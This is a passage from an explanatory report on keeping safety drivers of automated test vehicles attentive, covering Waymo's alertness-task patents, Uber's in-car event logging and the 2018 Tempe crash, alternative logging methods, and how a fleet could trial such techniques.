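The software has no direct way to tell how much the job is demanding of the driver. Instead, it tracks how long and how far the vehicle has travelled since the driver last interacted with it. With the example settings in the application, it works like this:

1. The software checks that the vehicle is moving in automated mode, with one safety driver and no passengers. Otherwise it gives no tasks.
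2. It starts a timer and a distance counter.
3. If the driver interacts with the system, for instance by commenting on how the vehicle is driving, the software resets both to zero.
4. If 20 minutes or 10 miles pass without an interaction, a voice asks for a specific button: "Please press the L2 button."
5. The driver has about 10 seconds to press it. A correct press resets the timer and the counter.
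6. After a wrong press or none, the voice asks for a different button and the driver gets another 10 seconds.
7. If the driver fails again, the software logs the failure and alerts a dispatcher, who can call the driver or suggest a break. The vehicle can also sound an alarm, play loud music or vibrate the seat.

The thresholds can vary by up to 30% so that drivers don't learn when to expect a request. A 10-mile threshold might become 7 miles after one task and 13 after another.

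### A fast drive and a slow one

A vehicle reaches the 10-mile threshold before the 20-minute threshold if it averages more than 30 miles per hour, and after it at lower speeds.

Suppose a driver sets off at 9:00 on an empty highway at 60 miles per hour. At 9:10, after 10 miles, the driver hears a request to press L2 and does so. At 9:16 the vehicle brakes for no obvious reason and the driver records a comment, so the next request comes at 9:26 instead of 9:20.

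Another driver sets off at the same time through quiet suburbs at 25 miles per hour. The 20 minutes run out after 8.3 miles, so this driver gets no task request until 9:20. If the driver comments at 9:15 that the vehicle gave a cyclist too little room, the request moves to 9:35. A driver who comments every 15 minutes never gets a task.

In an hour with nothing to report, the highway driver would get six requests and the suburban driver three. Random variation would change these numbers slightly. With a 7-mile threshold, even a driver going 25 miles per hour would reach the distance threshold before the time threshold, after about 17 minutes.

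Giving more tasks on fast roads makes sense because they are often monotonous and a late takeover there is more dangerous, but a slow road can be just as dull. Most of the vigilance decrement occurs in the first 15 minutes, so a task given after 20 minutes would come too late to prevent much of it. The general-knowledge questions that reduced missed hazards in Mishler and Chen's experiment came every five or six minutes. Hutchings and colleagues allow for other settings, including a 10-minute limit, which would probably suit suburban routes better.

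### Comments and passengers

Resetting the clock after a comment assumes that a driver who reports is engaged. This is reasonable up to a point, since a driver who describes late braking has presumably noticed it. But a driver closely watching a row of parked cars, with a foot over the brake, may say nothing for 20 minutes and get a task they don't need. Another driver could avoid tasks by making a trivial comment now and then. The application also mentions rating how important a comment is, and a fleet could use that rating to decide which comments reset the clock. Recording the comment may also take the driver's eyes off the road.

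The rule about passengers is harder to defend. Hutchings and colleagues expect another person in the vehicle to make the driver more attentive, so the software can switch the tasks off. That may be true of a second operator with duties of their own, but a passenger looking at a phone in the back seat is unlikely to have much effect. Under this rule, an operator carrying a paying passenger, as some Avride operators do, would get no tasks.

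### Holding a task back

The design includes several rules meant to keep tasks away from difficult moments. The software can cancel a task if the driver interacts with the system again within a set time. It can also delay a task until the vehicle has passed through an intersection, or give one while the vehicle is stopped at a red light. Because the software has the planned route, it can also give a task shortly before a complex stretch to make the driver more alert.

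Experimental evidence supports withholding tasks at such moments. In *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention*, Kobus, St. John and Risser (2008) report on a US Army project in which people watched a screen for targets. Also having to put strings of spoken digits in order reduced their misses overall, but they detected targets less well while working on the digits. Pressing one button is much easier than reordering digits, but the design also includes harder tasks, such as pressing L2 once, L3 twice and L4 three times.

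A task before a complex stretch therefore has to end before the stretch begins. At 60 miles per hour a vehicle covers about 270 metres in 10 seconds, and a driver who fails the first request gets another 10 seconds, so the first voice request would need to come at least a third of a mile before the stretch. The benefit may also fade as soon as the task ends, as it did with the trivia games.

A more serious difficulty is that the vehicle rates how demanding the road is partly from its own sensor data. If the software fails to recognise a van stopped in the lane, it may also classify the road as quiet and request L2 just as the driver needs to brake. Map-based rules, such as "no tasks within 200 metres of a junction", avoid some of this because they don't depend on detection, but they would not help with a van stopped halfway along a straight road.

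Drivers need permission to ignore a request. In the basic design, a driver who ignores a spoken request because they are watching a cyclist gets a second request 10 seconds later and then a failure on their record. A fleet could add a "busy" button that postpones the task, or tell dispatchers to check the video before assuming that the driver was tired. The button would need limits, because a driver could otherwise postpone every task.

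The software can also give tasks more often to drivers who have recently made mistakes or responded slowly, to new drivers, and to those who get bored quickly on highways. It can do the same at night and on long trips. Whether this is wise depends on why a driver is missing requests. More tasks might help an underloaded driver, but one who is short of sleep or worn out by monitoring needs a break. Hutchings and colleagues provide for breaks, and for pulling the vehicle over when a driver's responses suggest severe fatigue, but the software would be giving extra tasks before then.

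### What a correct press shows

A driver who presses L2 on request is awake and has understood the request, but can do this without looking at the road. Someone watching television, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash reportedly was, could probably still press the right button. *Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) similarly treats readiness to take over as requiring both responsiveness and awareness of conditions outside the vehicle, but a button press tests only responsiveness.

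A button press also shows only that the driver was awake when they pressed it. If a fleet relied on button presses alone, a driver who fell asleep just after answering a request could go undetected for 10 minutes and 10 miles on a highway before the next one. A camera that detects closed eyes would be much quicker.

Questions about the road come closer to testing attention. Hutchings and colleagues suggest asking drivers to describe objects around the vehicle, since its sensors could help check the answers. *Testing situational awareness of drivers tasked with monitoring a vehicle* (Hutchings, van der Lowe and Starostenko, 2024), a patent Waymo filed in July 2020, takes this further with software that looks for a signal that the driver may be distracted, then generates a question from the driving context.

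A follow-on application of the same title, filed in May 2024, specifies such a signal, which is the driver giving no feedback after a certain type of event. The idea would work well with hazard call-outs at fixed places. If a driver who should say "crossing, clear" says nothing, the vehicle could prompt the driver to say what is ahead. According to Prosecution Insights, a site that tracks patent applications, a US examiner rejected 18 of the 20 claims in January 2026 because they covered an abstract idea, in effect one person supervising another. The rejection concerns what Waymo can patent and doesn't show whether the method works.

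The software can check an answer only against what it has detected. If the driver mentions a pedestrian that the sensors missed, the software may mark a correct and useful answer as wrong. Questions about the road may also test attention better than a button press does without maintaining it any better, since they did not reduce missed hazards in Mishler and Chen's experiment.

### Watching the driver's eyes

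The 2018 application also includes a trigger based on the driver's gaze rather than on time. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the software compares it with where an attentive driver would look, given the planned route and nearby objects. If the vehicle is turning right, for example, the driver should mainly be looking left for oncoming traffic. A driver who keeps staring straight ahead may be tired, distracted or too trusting of the vehicle, and the software can respond by starting the button tasks.

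The expected pattern can come from recordings of attentive drivers in similar situations, or from statistics on where other road users tend to appear and how fast they approach. A fleet could collect those statistics without recording any drivers.

This trigger has a clear advantage over the schedule because it leaves attentive drivers alone and can identify someone who is awake but has stopped checking the road. However, a driver can look in the right place and still not be ready to act, as the crashes in the Swedish test-track study showed.

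A driver can also have a good reason to look somewhere the system doesn't expect. If the expected gaze pattern depends on objects the software has detected, a driver watching a child the software has missed will seem inattentive, and may get a request just when the child needs their full attention. A pattern based on where people usually appear is less prone to this error, because it includes glances at gaps between parked cars whether or not the software has detected anyone there.

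### Tasks that begin when attention lapses

Nobody appears to have tested the gaze trigger on safety drivers, but the Army project tested the general idea of waiting for inattention. Kobus and colleagues first looked for signals that predicted missed targets and settled on four: how wide people's eyes were open, how much their heads nodded and two measures from brain recordings. Together these explained 42% of the variation in how often people missed targets, but no single one explained more than 13%. A fleet camera that measured only eyelids would therefore probably fail to detect a lot of inattention.

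The signals also worked much better for some people than for others. When fitted to each person separately, the same four measures accounted for between 32% and 91% of the variation, so a working system might need tuning to each driver. Test fleet operators are also unlikely to want their drivers wearing brain-recording equipment for a whole shift.

In the project's final experiment, people watched for targets for 40 minutes and were given a demanding mental task either when the system detected inattention or at random times. They missed 17% fewer targets when the task was triggered by inattention than when it came at random, although misses increased over the session in both conditions. This is direct evidence that the timing of a task affects how many targets people miss. Both conditions included tasks, so the experiment does not show how either would compare with no task.

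Participants in an earlier experiment did one 45-minute session without interruptions and another in which every missed target triggered either a digit task or a plain alarm. The interruptions reduced misses by about 30%, and the alarm worked as well as the digit tasks, though people found it more frustrating. Each interruption also showed participants that they had just missed a target, which may have been enough to make them try harder. A test vehicle could seldom give such feedback, because safety drivers don't normally press a button for every hazard they notice.

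Two later experiments gave the tasks on a schedule and found no benefit. In *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011), 16 people at a US Air Force base watched simulated video of two street intersections for suspicious behaviour. Neither an alarm nor a mental task at irregular intervals improved detection, and the researchers concluded that a system may have to monitor people for inattention to get the benefit. *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (Carretta and French, 2012) used a schedule that resembled the timing of the inattention-triggered tasks and again found no effect.

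The 2011 result is weaker evidence against schedules than it appears. The experiment had 16 participants and only 18 targets per session, about one every two and a half minutes, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The monitoring tasks also differed, since people in the original study looked for a slightly larger truck icon that appeared for 0.4 seconds, whereas French and colleagues' participants looked for 11 kinds of behaviour that typically stayed in view for 11 seconds. Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions also helped without any system to detect inattention.

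A fleet could reasonably give tasks both when a camera detects a lapse and on a schedule. The driver would still get the scheduled tasks if the camera missed a lapse.

### What Waymo says it does

Waymo's September 2020 safety report describes "In-Car Tasks" that break up long periods of supervision and help assess alertness (Waymo, 2020). Drivers also took a reaction-time test when they arrived at work and completed a fatigue survey at the end of each break. Alarms went off if a driver closed their eyes or looked away from the road. The safety report gives no thresholds for the tasks, so they may have followed a different schedule from the one in the patent application.

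*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) proposes a broader system for preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue during testing. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) reports that either the driver or a computer can start a task during monotonous driving. The tasks seem to include questions about the weather and road conditions, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. A driver could answer some of these, such as whether it is raining, without having checked the traffic recently.

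The tasks are only one part of the framework. Drivers learn to recognise fatigue and report it to supervisors, who can prescribe a break or exercise. If the monitoring system detects possible fatigue, it can warn the driver with a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat, and send live video to remote staff. A second alert follows when the vehicle switches to manual control, in case a tired driver has disengaged the automation by accident. Waymo can also assign other work for the day to a driver who is too tired to drive.

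Neither the safety report's account of this programme nor the 2018 patent application compares drivers with and without tasks, and the abstract of the 2022 framework gives no results. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo based its case for active measures on an analysis of more than ten years of road operations, but gives no figures from it. Even if Waymo showed that its drivers had fewer crashes under the whole programme, it would be hard to tell whether the tasks contributed to the reduction or whether it came mostly from the breaks and cameras.

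## Data logging and other duties that take the eyes off the road

Waymo's button presses are meant to keep the safety driver alert. Drivers also have duties that serve the engineers, chiefly recording what the vehicle did wrong. Waymo's software treats a driver's comment as a sign of engagement, but a driver who logs events on a screen has to look away from the road. Uber's test programme is the best-documented example, because federal investigators examined how its drivers worked after a fatal crash in 2018. The investigators attributed the crash to a cause other than logging.

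### From two people to one

When Uber began testing in Pittsburgh in 2016, each vehicle carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat alongside, followed the vehicle's path on a laptop and noted anything of interest, such as an unexpected manoeuvre. The fullest account of the arrangement is the final crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* adds that the event tagger called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base.

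Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet to the middle of the dashboard. While the vehicle was moving, the driver could use the tablet to tag events outside (such as a stopped school bus), odd actions by the automated system, and problems with equipment in the cabin. Each tag took one or two taps, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber told drivers to tag an event as soon as they safely could.

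After a takeover, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for harmless but unusual behaviour. The driver was supposed to press one if possible, then report the details to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. The timing was poor because the driver had just started steering by hand and might still be dealing with whatever had prompted the takeover. At 45 miles per hour, the top speed in Uber's tests, a vehicle covers about 200 metres in ten seconds. A busy driver could ignore the icons, but a prompt that is about to disappear encourages people to hurry.

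Uber described the logging differently in public. Its spokesperson Sarah Abboud told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that drivers would enter the reason for a disengagement when they were at a stop sign or red light, or when it was otherwise safe. In another statement, quoted by CityLab (2018), Uber said it could annotate each intervention from the vehicle's logs after the vehicle returned to base. These accounts are compatible if drivers tapped an icon immediately and the details were added later. But if the logs were good enough to replace the second person's notes, it is less clear why the driver had to tap anything while the vehicle was moving.

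Uber told investigators that using one person per vehicle allowed it to run more vehicles, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do. Abboud said that Uber was building cars every day and could staff them this way "rather than hiring on a ton more". Uber later told Wired that cost was not a factor, which is hard to reconcile with Abboud's explanation unless the company was short of trained drivers rather than money.

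### What employees objected to

Some Uber employees worried that people working alone would struggle to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. According to Ubergizmo (2018), Uber delayed the change from two people per vehicle to one to give drivers more training. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, told Wired (*I'm the Operator*, 2022) that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, which needs fewer takeovers. He and other training staff were uneasy about the change. Uber kept two people in vehicles that were testing new hardware or software configurations.

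A software engineer made a more specific objection in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, comparing the combined job to watching a phone 10 to 15% of the time. That percentage seems to be an impression rather than a measurement. If each look at the tablet lasted two seconds, it would be three to four and a half looks a minute.

How much a driver has to log depends heavily on how good the software is. According to figures cited by CityLab, Uber's vehicles averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on one Tempe loop in March 2017, or about 45 interventions an hour at 30 miles per hour. By March 2018 the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles, which would mean two or three interventions an hour at the same speed. A logging tablet that is manageable with mature software could therefore be a serious burden with an early version.

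Uber and its former drivers also disagreed about the second person's job. Uber said this person only took notes and was never responsible for safety. Ryan Kelley, a former driver in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that his co-drivers watched the pavements for people about to step into the road. Kelley was not a neutral witness, because he had lost his job over a stop sign and disputed the dismissal. Still, a person whose duties include calling out road signs must look outside at least some of the time, whether or not the company considers that a safety role.

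On 13 March 2018, five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to ask for a second person in every car and a much smaller fleet. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), he also warned that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

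### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber safety driver was alone in a Volvo on a test route she had covered 73 times in automated mode. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the automated system had been driving for the last 19. At 9:58 pm, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, some distance from the nearest crossing.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the vehicle's lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the driver act. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during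 automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The design therefore relied on the driver to see Herzberg, but the driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up only about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit and killed Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

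The driver spent almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the vehicle was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest look, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

### Tablet or phone

The driver told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat.

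The tablet's records contradict part of this. She last used it more than 19 minutes before the crash, when the system disengaged and she took over, tagged the event and switched the automation back on. After that, the tablet displayed nothing that required her input. The records can rule out tapping during that time, but they do not show by themselves where she was looking.

The cabin video and the phone records fill most of that gap. Before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. Her later looks were towards the same place. Hulu's records show that her account streamed a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. The phone was out of the camera's view, so no image shows her watching it.

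Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking company messages on Slack, Gizmodo reports. This differs from what she had told investigators. If it were true, her work would have distracted her, though not through logging. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*.

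The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It named Uber's weak oversight of drivers, inadequate risk assessment and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. She entered only one tag in 39 minutes, long before the crash, so a fleet cannot use the case to judge how dangerous logging is.

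### A missing colleague and a habit of looking down

The crash is better evidence about the effect of removing the second person from the car. Investigators concluded that this took away a safeguard and gave the driver more to do. An event tagger might well not have seen Herzberg in time, since the job involved looking at a laptop. But the driver very probably would not have streamed a programme for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

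Two drivers whom Uber dismissed for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would not have done it with someone beside them, though they had an obvious reason to blame the policy of working alone. Uber's records are too limited to test the claim. The company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, a period that covers both solo and two-person staffing, and its managers checked cabin video infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem.

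When an employer lets drivers look down at a screen as part of the job, a supervisor watching cabin video cannot easily tell whether a driver is entering a tag or a text message. Drivers may also lose track of their own screen use. Adam Caplinger, one of the two dismissed drivers, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember.

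Uber's phone rule left some room for this confusion. It banned hand-held phones but allowed drivers to use a mounted, hands-free device for official purposes such as navigation. Investigators noticed a slot just below the tablet that could hold a phone where the driver would easily see it. A supervisor who regularly reviewed the video could have told a quick tap on the tablet from a 26-second look at something beneath it, but this driver's supervisor did not report reviewing any video of her.

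### What a look away costs

Measurements of the harm have to come from elsewhere, and the best-known comes from the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving around Washington, DC. In 2006 Klauer and colleagues reported that looking away from the road for a total of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car devices similarly recommend that a driver be able to complete a task with looks of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total.

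One or two taps on a tablet would probably meet that standard, but both figures are for manual driving. Manual drivers can slow down or wait for a straight stretch before looking away, whereas safety drivers have to take over to slow the vehicle. When safety drivers look away also depends on when the vehicle does something worth recording.

In the Tempe crash, the vehicle came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to recognise a pedestrian and brake, that leaves 0.4 seconds to spare. Even a quick, permitted tap on the tablet at that moment could have used up that time, though braking late would still have reduced the impact speed.

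Such coincidences should be rare. A driver who makes 12 tags an hour at two seconds each looks away from the road for 24 seconds, less than 1% of the time, whereas the Tempe driver looked down about a third of the time. However, drivers make tags just after the vehicle has behaved oddly, when whatever caused the behavior may still be nearby.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that people take longer to resume control of an automated vehicle if they have been doing a visual task or holding a device. In most of this research, drivers get an alert when they need to take over, but a safety driver looking at a tablet often does not.

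Kusch and Frank (2023), in *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt*, compared takeovers with and without a warning in a project for Germany's statutory accident insurers. During an automated drive on a test track, 19 people planned delivery routes on a screen and 18 had no task. When a sound gave them ten seconds' notice, people in both groups took over in time. When they had to notice the problem themselves from a gradual visual change, the planning task made the risk of a late takeover two and a half times as high. Some people did not react at all because they never noticed the problem.

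This result is the most relevant to a safety driver, because a vehicle that fails to slow for an obstacle gives the same kind of gradual, silent sign. It also suggests that studies with alarms seriously understate the harm of a visual task. But planning a route is much longer and more absorbing than tapping an icon, and the groups were small, so the 150% is better taken as a warning about paperwork, messages and long forms than as an estimate for a single tag.

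In the experiment, the planning task also had a benefit: it relieved underload, though it raised workload slightly above the ideal. On a scale from 0 to 200, where 100 is ideal, people with the task averaged 118 and people without it averaged 81.

### Eyes, hands and memory

The commentary experiments showed that a spoken task can slow a driver's response to a hazard, but it leaves the driver's eyes on the road. A driver who is reading a tablet when a child runs out may not see the child at all, except perhaps as movement at the edge of their vision. Tapping the screen also takes a hand away from the wheel, though Uber required its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

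Kusch and Frank explain such conflicts with threaded cognition, a theory in which people can carry on two tasks together until both need the same mental or physical resource. One task then has to wait. The researchers concentrated on three demands that they expected to interfere most with a takeover:

- using the eyes and hands together
- recalling facts
- remembering how far one has got with an unfinished task

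A driver who logs an event from a menu has to look at the screen and reach for it, recall which category covers, for example, a false detection of a cyclist, and keep their place if traffic interrupts them. An unfinished form gives the driver a reason to look down again, even after they have sensibly stopped logging to watch a junction.

The evidence for treating the three demands separately is limited. In an online experiment with 56 people, Kusch and Frank made the planning task harder in one of the three ways for each group. Only the extra facts to remember had the expected effect. The researchers noted that the experiment had little statistical power, and they increased the difficulty of the version that loaded the eyes and hands before using it in a driving simulator. The result suggests that a hands-free task can still interfere if it makes the driver remember a lot, but it does not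 show that looking at a screen is harmless.

Kusch and Frank used this work and other reviews to develop a traffic-light classification for employers whose staff will travel in automated cars. It sorts tasks by their properties into green (suitable), yellow (suitable under some conditions) and red (unsuitable). This lets an employer assess a task nobody has tested. It also distinguishes between very different tasks with the same name, since "data entry" could mean pressing one button or filling in a page of text.

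The classification is for people who are allowed to stop watching the road until the car alerts them, such as a care worker doing paperwork between visits. A fleet should apply it more strictly, because a task rated green for the care worker could well be red for a safety driver.

### Other ways to record the same event

A test vehicle already records a great deal. Uber's stored sensor data, video and the system's decisions in enough detail for the company to replay the seconds before the crash. The driver mainly adds to this record by marking events that deserve attention and explaining why. Marking an event is especially valuable when the system has detected nothing wrong, because engineers searching the logs for disengagements would never find the event.

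A fleet can collect this information in several ways:

| Method | What it takes from the driver | What the engineers get |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet tag while moving | Eyes and a hand, briefly | The time and a fixed category |
| Second crew member | Very little, apart from some talking | The time and a full note, made at once |
| Voice note | Speech and some thought | The time and a reason in the driver's own words |
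| Single button on the wheel | A thumb press | The time only |
| Marking after the drive | Nothing while driving, unless the driver has to remember events | A considered account, but with some events forgotten |

A former driver told CityLab that Uber's cars sometimes braked sharply for steam rising from a hole in the road. With a **second crew member** aboard, the driver can check the mirror and watch the vehicle recover while the other person writes "braked for steam, no obstacle". The note is prompt and specific, and it can include things the sensors missed. However, the fleet has to pay another salary, and it should not count on the second person to watch the road while writing.

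A driver can record the reason for an event in a voice note, such as "Braked for steam, nothing there," which takes about two seconds. Software can transcribe the recording, though someone may have to sort remarks that do not fit a category. The main danger is that the driver starts composing the note while the situation is still developing. A simple rule would be to speak only once the vehicle is behaving normally again, and to let the recording supply the exact time. Drivers also need permission to be brief and ungrammatical, since trying to sound like an expert may slow them down.

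A **single button** on the steering wheel is the least demanding method for a driver working alone. The driver can press it with a thumb without looking, and keep both hands where they are needed for a takeover. The button doesn't record why the driver pressed it, so an analyst has to work out the reason from the video. That is easy if the cause is visible, such as steam, and hard if the driver pressed because a pedestrian looked about to step out. The driver also presses after the event, so the software should save perhaps the previous 30 seconds. One button is better than several because choosing between them requires some of the thinking that the method is meant to remove.

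**Marking events after the drive** removes the distraction but relies on the driver's memory if nothing marked them during the drive. Uber's main Tempe route was an 11-mile loop, and a driver who repeats it for hours may not remember on which lap the vehicle braked for steam. Trying to remember such details until the end also adds to the demands on the driver's memory during the drive. The time for reporting is limited too. Uber's drivers had a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes at the end of each shift, which would allow at most 45 seconds per event if there were 20 to discuss.

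Waiting for a red light to type, as Abboud described, is still risky because an automated vehicle moves off by itself when the light changes, whether or not the driver has finished. Caplinger's experience shows how easily a driver can continue a task begun at a standstill after the vehicle starts moving. If a fleet wants drivers to type, it should have them pull over first, or it should at least lock the screen until the vehicle is parked.

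For a driver working alone, the best method is probably to mark events with a button on the wheel during the drive and review the marked clips afterwards. The driver then doesn't have to remember when something happened, and the video helps them recall why. A short voice note is worth adding for events that the video would not explain. When new software needs an intervention every minute or two, even this method interrupts the driver repeatedly, and it is better to have a second crew member do the logging. No published experiment appears to have compared these methods on safety drivers, so this ranking is based on how much each one demands of the eyes, hands and memory.

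### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with two people in every vehicle. The person in the driver's seat now only monitored the road and took over when necessary. The person in the passenger seat did the tagging and acted as a second observer. Uber renamed both of them mission specialists and trained them to communicate with each other.

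The company also limited drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. It had previously allowed up to ten hours. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. A system like this would very probably have caught the Tempe driver's longest looks. It might have missed many of the others, since her downward looks averaged 2.56 seconds, according to Wired.

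At first, Uber tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour, with Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber made these changes all at once, so later results could not have shown how much difference the second person made. Dividing the duties is still the clearest lesson the company drew about logging, because it took the tablet away from the driver.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

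The UK government's non-statutory code of practice on automated vehicle trials applies the ordinary laws on hand-held phones to safety drivers. Its first edition, in 2015, also advised them to keep looking where a normal driver would look, so that their appearance would not mislead other road users. Frequent glances at a tablet would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

Two other documents focus more on the people who supervise test vehicles. PAS 1884, which the British standards body BSI published in 2021, is a guide to the role of safety operators in trials. SAE J3018 covers on-road testing of prototype systems with a trained fallback driver in the vehicle. Both are voluntary, and a company that follows either must still decide which data its drivers should collect and how.

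The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two people with clearly divided duties for early testing, when there is most to record. This recommendation comes closest to settling who should do the logging, and the natural division is the one Uber adopted after the crash. The guidance is less helpful to a company that has moved to one person per vehicle, as Uber had when it gave its drivers the tablet.

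US federal guidance offered even less at the time. The NTSB criticised NHTSA's 2017 policy for giving developers little specific advice on training and overseeing their drivers. The 2018 version suggested that states consider requirements for the drivers of test vehicles, but gave no examples. A company that relies on one person per vehicle therefore needs its own rule, which should cover work messages, navigation and forms as well as event tags, because looking down for any of them takes the driver's eyes off the road just as much.

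## How to test whether a technique helps a fleet

No developer appears to have published a comparison of safety drivers with and without commentary, call-outs or light tasks, so a fleet will have to run its own trial to find out whether one of these techniques works. The trial described here compares commentary with silence, but the same design would also work for a quiz or a button press.

### Why crashes and sleepiness ratings are poor measures

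Crashes are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to be a practical measure. According to the University of York, a company must drive 11.6 million km without a collision to claim with 95% confidence that its vehicles average 3.85 million km between collisions. By a standard calculation, a fleet needs roughly 70 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that a technique halves the crash rate. At Avride's rate of 21 incidents in five months, reaching that total would take nearly two years with half the drivers using the technique, and the software would change many times in that period.

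Takeovers on public roads are much more common but hard to interpret. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that only a tiny fraction of disengagements are related to safety. A driver who takes over more often may be more alert or just more nervous.

Sleepiness ratings are easy to collect but too indirect to test a technique, since the sleepy BMW employees took over just as fast. A fleet could still use the Karolinska scale to check that its test shifts were dull enough to be realistic.

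Detecting hazards is close to a safety driver's job, and TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* notes that examiners can measure this skill reliably. The evidence linking the skill to collisions comes from manual drivers, so a fleet should also measure whether its safety drivers take over in time.

### The drivers and the shifts

Each driver should supervise both silently and while speaking, so that naturally quick and slow people affect both conditions equally. With four shifts per driver, half the drivers could go in the order silent, speaking, speaking, silent, and the other half in the order speaking, silent, silent, speaking. Steady improvement from getting used to the test then cancels out.

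All the drivers should finish their commentary training before the first shift, so that the trial doesn't mix up the effect of training with the effect of speaking. Some drivers may carry on commentating in their heads during the silent shifts, which would shrink the difference between conditions, but a fleet with trained drivers mainly needs to know whether they should talk aloud. To deal with the placebo objection, the company should tell drivers to search actively for hazards in both conditions and explain that it doesn't know which works better. The silent shifts also have to be free of conversation. Cockram and colleagues told their participants not to chat with the safety driver for this reason.

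Test shifts should be as long as real ones, whereas most experiments on commentary and light tasks use shorter sessions. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of supervision, so a realistic shift might be two blocks of two hours with a break between them.

### Staging the failures

AVSC is firm that nobody should inject faults on public roads to evaluate a driver, which leaves a closed track or a simulator. AVSC recommends fault-injection practice as part of refresher training, and BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021) covers skills tests and refreshers. A fleet may therefore be able to use time it has already set aside for these sessions.

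The Swedish test-track study by Victor and colleagues is a good model for realism, because a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the supposedly automated car. But the surprise works only once per person, so each of the 76 participants gave only one result.

Simulators produce results faster. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people through eight automated drives each. In every drive, the car overtook slower traffic and steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position so that people could not learn where to look. However, each drive lasted less than two minutes, which was too short for anyone to get bored.

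In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 people each face six silent failures on one loop of road. They varied where on the loop each person started so that every failure came first, second and so on equally often. A fleet could do something similar by preparing four matched sets of failures and rotating them across each driver's four shifts.

The sets have to match closely because differences between hazards are likely to affect takeover timing more than speaking does. In Wang and colleagues' study, people took over with about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and with about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. Either difference could hide a delay of a few tenths of a second caused by speaking.

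The fleet's own incident reports are the best source of failures to stage. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded how two production driver-assistance systems behaved on a winding country road, then used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifted into the oncoming lane. They also staged phantom braking, in which a car brakes when nothing is in its way. In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) developed 12 takeover scenarios for Level 3 cars. A fleet could also use these, but it would have to remove any takeover alerts and spread the scenarios over a shift.

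Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a test programme's safety case must consider how well safety drivers cope with the failures its vehicles are expected to produce. A trial result therefore applies to software that fails in roughly the same way and about as often. If failures become much rarer, drivers have more time to lose attention between them, and the fleet should repeat the trial.

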